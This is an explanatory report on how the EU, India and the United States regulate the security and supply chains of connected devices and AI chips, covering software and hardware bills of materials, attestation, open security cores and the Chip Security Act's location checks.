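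The robot listing sets no security standard for US-made robots, although the flaw that exposed thousands of homes in early 2026 would have been just as serious in one of them. An American company can sell a robot with a default password, unsigned firmware and a processor that nobody has inspected, as long as the robot meets the Buy American standard, contains no banned logic-bearing part and passes the usual radio test.

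## How makers could be required to show what a device contains

From 11 December 2027, the European Union's main device-security law will apply the same duties to products such as robots wherever they are made. A maker that can't document how it meets those duties won't be allowed to sell in the EU. India already requires government certification for internet-connected security cameras, while the United States has planned a voluntary label.

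### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to another device or a network. This category includes chips sold separately. The act excludes cars, medical devices and certified aviation products, which have their own rules, and products developed or modified exclusively for defence. It therefore exempts an attack drone built for an army but covers a commercial GPU module sold in Europe, even if a drone company buys it.

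Makers will have to assess the security risks of each product, sell it without known exploitable flaws and protect its programs and data against unauthorised changes. They must also provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

Makers must exercise "due diligence" when they use parts from other companies, so that those parts don't weaken the finished product. The act's introduction suggests checking that a component has its own conformity mark, gets regular updates and has no publicly registered flaws, and sometimes testing it further. These checks would catch a chip with a known weakness, but would be unlikely to catch a Trojan, which appears in no register. A maker that finds a flaw in a chip must tell the chip company and deal with the flaw in its own product.

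The act also requires a software bill of materials, a list of the components in the product's software. Unlike the due-diligence duty, the list doesn't cover hardware, so a camera maker must record its code libraries but need not name the foundry that made its processor. The definition doesn't make clear whether the list must include a model's weights, which are data rather than code. Makers don't have to publish the list, but authorities can ask for it when they need it to check compliance.

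How strictly anyone checks depends on the type of product:

| Product | Category | Who assesses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot vacuum | Ordinary | The maker |
| Home security camera | Important, class I | The maker, if it fully applies a recognised European standard; otherwise an outside body |
| ASIC or FPGA with security-related functions | Important, class I | The same as for the camera |
| Tamper-resistant microprocessor | Important, class II | An outside body or a European certification scheme |
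| Drone built only for military use | Exempt | Nobody under this act |

A robot vacuum does not fall into a listed chip's category just because it contains that chip. An accelerator without security functions would probably count as ordinary too, so its designer could assess it without an outside reviewer, even though its circuits produce every answer the model gives.

In a type examination, an outside body studies the maker's technical documents and examines specimens of one or more critical parts. The maker then declares that the units it produces match the approved type. The examiner can't publish the evaluation report without the maker's consent, so a household will see the conformity mark but little of the evidence behind it.

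Part of the act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. The products covered include baby monitors and smartwatches, according to the Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Makers must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a fix is available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting.

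A maker has to report a flaw when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. Makris and Finisterre's demonstration on their own Unitree robots would not have met that test, although from December 2027 the maker would have to fix such a flaw even if no one had attacked. A maker also can't report a Trojan that it doesn't know about.

### India's rules for security cameras

India asks makers more about the chip. Its electronics ministry set security requirements for cameras in an order of 9 April 2024 and gave makers six months to comply, according to Khaitan & Co's *Sharper Watch* (2024). Counterpoint Research's *CCTV Firms Brace for Disruption as India Tightens Regulations* explains that the requirements applied first to government purchases and then to every camera on sale, and that the ministry moved the deadline to April 2025. Since 1 April 2026, internet-connected cameras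 have needed a certificate from the government's testing directorate, STQC.

Makers have to disclose the country of origin of the main chip and the firmware. OrissaPost reports that they also submit hardware, software and sometimes source code to government laboratories. Under STQC's *Procedure for CCTV Testing Evaluation and Certification* (2024), laboratories check that the debugging ports, which engineers use to read or control a chip, are off or protected, that each camera has its own cryptographic keys, and that the case resists or detects tampering. They can also audit the factory. A certificate lasts three years, subject to follow-up audits.

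Some of these tests are weaker than they look. If a chip has a protected area for running sensitive code, the maker must switch it on, but a camera whose chip lacks one passes that item without further assessment. A maker may also submit an engineering model with extra access points instead of a production unit. This makes testing easier, but someone must then confirm that the cameras on sale have the same parts.

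STQC's *Guidance on supply chain security aspects covered in the Essential Requirements* (2024) tells laboratories testing cameras for government buyers to examine a bill of materials, the circuit-board design and X-ray images of the board. The laboratories also use invoices and technical papers to verify that the main chip and firmware don't come from a country that shares a land border with India, such as China. A maker that develops the chip or firmware itself doesn't need an invoice for it.

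The X-rays could expose an extra component like those alleged in the Supermicro story, but the maker supplies the images, so this works only if they show a typical board. The X-rays would show nothing about the circuits inside the processor, and an invoice shows only who sold the processor.

The rules have changed the market quickly. Chinese companies held about a third of it before April 2026 and have been effectively unable to sell since, according to Business Standard's *Homegrown firms rush to fill network camera gap as Chinese players blocked* (2026). By August, Indian firms had certificates for 196 models, and makers had switched to main chips from Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Singapore. Certification has therefore worked much like a ban based on country of origin, but it also involves testing the product's ports, keys and software.

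Enforcement is weaker. More than 700 of roughly 770 internet-camera listings on Amazon and Flipkart were for models missing from the public database of approved products, according to a report described in Hindustan Times' *Amazon, Flipkart review CCTV camera listings on selling platforms in India* (2026). Buyers therefore had no official assurance for about nine in ten listings, though the cameras were not necessarily insecure.

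Officials quoted in Singh's *Intelligence Agencies Flag Security Risks In 'Made In India' CCTV Cameras* also said that some installed Indian-brand cameras contain Chinese processors and firmware. Many of these cameras may predate the April deadline. One official wanted hardware checks at sensitive sites because the brand and country on the label don't show whether a camera contains such parts.

Sending source code to a government laboratory also creates a risk, because a thief who broke in could study the code of many competing cameras in one place. The laboratory therefore needs good security.

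### The American label

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for wireless consumer devices, such as cameras and baby monitors. Under rules the FCC adopted in March 2024, an accredited laboratory tests the product against criteria from NIST. A code on the box links to a public page with information such as how long the maker will provide updates.

The label would help a shopper compare two cameras, unlike the EU's unpublished documents or an Indian test file. But its criteria focus on passwords, updates and data protection, so a product could earn the label without anyone examining how its processor was made.

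The FCC opened an inquiry into the Chinese links of UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to lead the programme, and UL withdrew in December 2025, before makers could apply for the label. An executive order of June 2025 had told agencies to begin requiring the label in January 2027 for the consumer devices they buy, so UL's withdrawal left about a year to find a new leader and certify products. The requirement would make the label much less voluntary for companies that sell to the government.

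### What a list of parts can prove

A hardware bill of materials, which lists a device's physical parts, would fill the gap in the EU's software list. In September 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a framework for these hardware lists, written with industry. It gives companies common names and formats for describing parts, and suggests which details to share for purposes such as complying with a legal ban, looking for vulnerable parts or identifying supply risks. The framework is voluntary, and the FAR Council's proposed chip rule does not require hardware bills of materials.

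An entry for the smart camera's main chip might name Ambarella as the designer, Samsung as the foundry and ASE as the packaging company, along with the part and batch numbers. If researchers found a Trojan in that batch, the maker could search its lists and identify the affected cameras in minutes.

The entry itself proves only that somebody recorded those names. It can be wrong in several ways:

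- The list describes the approved design, but the factory ran short of a memory chip and fitted a substitute.
- A counterfeiter has put a false marking on the part.
- A supplier has lied, perhaps to avoid a ban.
- The list stops at the chip and leaves out the third-party IP inside it.

If each of 100 entries in a list has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the whole list is right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Such a list is still useful for finding most of the affected products after an incident, but it is poor evidence that a product contains no banned part.

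Part-by-part traceability tries to link each physical chip to its own history. A foundry would sign a record for each wafer, the packaging company would add one for each chip, and the camera factory would record the serial number of the board each chip went onto. If each record includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, nobody can change an earlier record unnoticed. But the method can't ensure that a record was true when it was signed, so if an insider alters the layout, the altered chip will still have a complete and correctly signed history.

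NIST's workshop report on semiconductor security, IR 8532, discusses, among other topics, reference data for testing and certifying components at each stage of the supply chain. Such data could matter more than the lists, because buyers who have no golden chip could use it as a reference.

FedTech's *How Government Can Assure Supply Chain Integrity* (2026) argues that federal buyers should ask vendors to trace every component and should weigh a good record alongside price. The article promotes Intel's traceability scheme, but it reasonably points out that chip companies have little reason to pay for detailed records while customers choose the cheapest part.

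### How a camera proves what it is running

A paper record can become separated from the chip it describes, but a secret key inside the chip is harder to separate and lets the device produce evidence about itself. Secure boot uses cryptographic signatures to stop a device from starting unapproved software. In attestation, the device sends a signed report on itself and its software to another party, the verifier.

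Both rely on a hash function, H, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits. Changing one weight in a model changes the fingerprint completely, and with a good hash function nobody can find a second file with the same fingerprint. For a smart camera, the process could work as follows.

1. In the factory, the chip generates a private key or a technician loads one. The chip company certifies the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. The factory also sets fuses that tell the chip whose firmware to accept.
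2. When the owner switches the camera on, the chip runs a small program that nobody can change after manufacture. The program checks the camera maker's signature on the firmware and stops if it is invalid.
3. Each stage checks the next before handing over control, up to the file that holds the model's weights. It also adds the file's fingerprint to a running measurement, R:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(file))

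4. The verifier, perhaps the maker's server, sends the camera a random number, n. The symbol ‖ in the formula means joining two values together, and the chip now joins R and n and signs the result with its private key.
5. The verifier checks the chip's certificate and signature, confirms that n is the number it just sent, and compares R with the value for approved firmware and weights.

The random number stops an intruder from replaying a report made before the camera was hacked. If R is wrong, the verifier can block the camera from joining a network or withhold the key to its encrypted weights. A drone could go through the same steps with a ground station before launch.

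Makers often leave the weights out of step 3, because hashing a large file delays start-up. The report would then cover the camera's firmware but not the weights, which determine what the camera classifies as a person.

### What attestation misses

| What somebody did | Would secure boot stop it? | Would the report reveal it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replaced the weights in storage | Yes, if it checks the weights | Yes, if R includes the weights |
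| Installed an old, flawed version of the maker's firmware | Only if the chip rejects old versions | Yes |
| Signed malicious firmware with the maker's stolen key | No | Yes, if the verifier keeps its own list of approved versions |
| Changed the weights in memory after start-up | No | No, unless the chip measures them again |
| Copied the chip's private key in the factory | No | No, and the thief's own device can pose as the camera |
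| Hid a Trojan in the accelerator during design | No | No |

The Trojan goes undetected because the factory installs the key after the chip's circuits are made. The key identifies the chip with the Trojan already in it, and the chip company certifies it in good faith. The measurement covers files, none of which describe the transistors, so the weight-swapping Trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built would not change the report.

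A Trojan in the main processor's security circuits could be worse, because it could produce the approved value of R whatever the camera is running. The verifier can't check the device independently, so it can't distinguish this report from a true one. A second chip from another company could take the measurements instead. This would help against such a Trojan, but the second chip still wouldn't examine the accelerator.

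Attestation is still valuable because most documented attacks on consumer devices used software. Laflamme warned that an intruder could replace the recognition model on a Unitree robot. Doing so would change the attestation measurement.

Locking a device down with closed debugging ports and signed firmware also makes it harder for independent researchers to find flaws. In most products the maker runs the verifier, so the owner has to trust the company to check its own product. If makers published the approved measurements and let owners request a report themselves, outsiders could compare the report with those measurements.

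### Open designs for the security core

The part of the chip that holds the key and signs the report is small compared with the whole processor, so it is a good candidate for public inspection. OpenTitan, a project backed by Google and the non-profit company lowRISC, publishes the design of a complete security chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open security block that companies can build into larger chips, mainly for data centres.

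With an open design, a buyer can search the code for a Trojan or try to prove that the private key never reaches an output, without the chip company's permission. Many buyers can share the cost of one thorough review. A laboratory can also compare an open design with the silicon, although it would also need the finished layout, which often contains the foundry's confidential cells.

Publishing the code doesn't show that the foundry made that circuit and nothing else. An attacker can also read the code and may use it to choose a trigger that the published tests don't activate. A larger limit is that the code covers only the security core, which could work correctly and sign an accurate report while a closed accelerator beside it misreads a stop sign. Opening the accelerator's design would address this, but that design is usually what a chip company sells, so a government would probably have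 to pay for access or make it a condition of a large order.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use similar technology to show where the chips are, so that fewer are smuggled into China. It would not require evidence of what the chips contain.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Regular inspections, written statements from companies or a location signal from the chip would count, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told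 Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Location signals can use the speed of light. A server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. If the reply takes t seconds and c is the speed of light, the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ c × t / 2

If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 km away and so cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays. The test works only if the private key stays in the chip, since a smuggler who extracted the key could answer from a computer in Singapore.

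Supporters point to the scale of smuggling. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion in American servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relaying an NBC report on the bill. Three security companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales. They acknowledged that they develop location technology and would benefit.

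The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warns that rushing them could damage foreign trust in American chips. The feasibility claim looks weak because Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Timing a chip's signed reply is also simple in principle, though doing it reliably around the world would be harder.

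The objection about trust is stronger. China's regulator had already cited the proposal when it accused Nvidia of putting backdoors in the H20, and foreign customers may not want a chip that the US government can monitor. Some would buy Chinese accelerators instead, even if the mechanism in the American chips only replied to a timing signal.

Mandated features can also create new weaknesses. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would help hackers. A location check is much less dangerous than a kill switch, but it adds code and a network connection that somebody has to secure. A data centre that keeps its accelerators off the internet would have to open a route to them. The bill is flexible enough to avoid these problems, because inspectors can count chips without adding anything to them. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for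 "periodic" rather than surprise inspections, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. On 8 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that the House had included it in the annual defence bill and that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days.

If the bill passes, how much reason foreign customers still have to distrust the chips will depend on the mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. If the design of the location check were published, customers could see that it only reports a position, but they would still need a way to confirm that the chips they receive follow that design.
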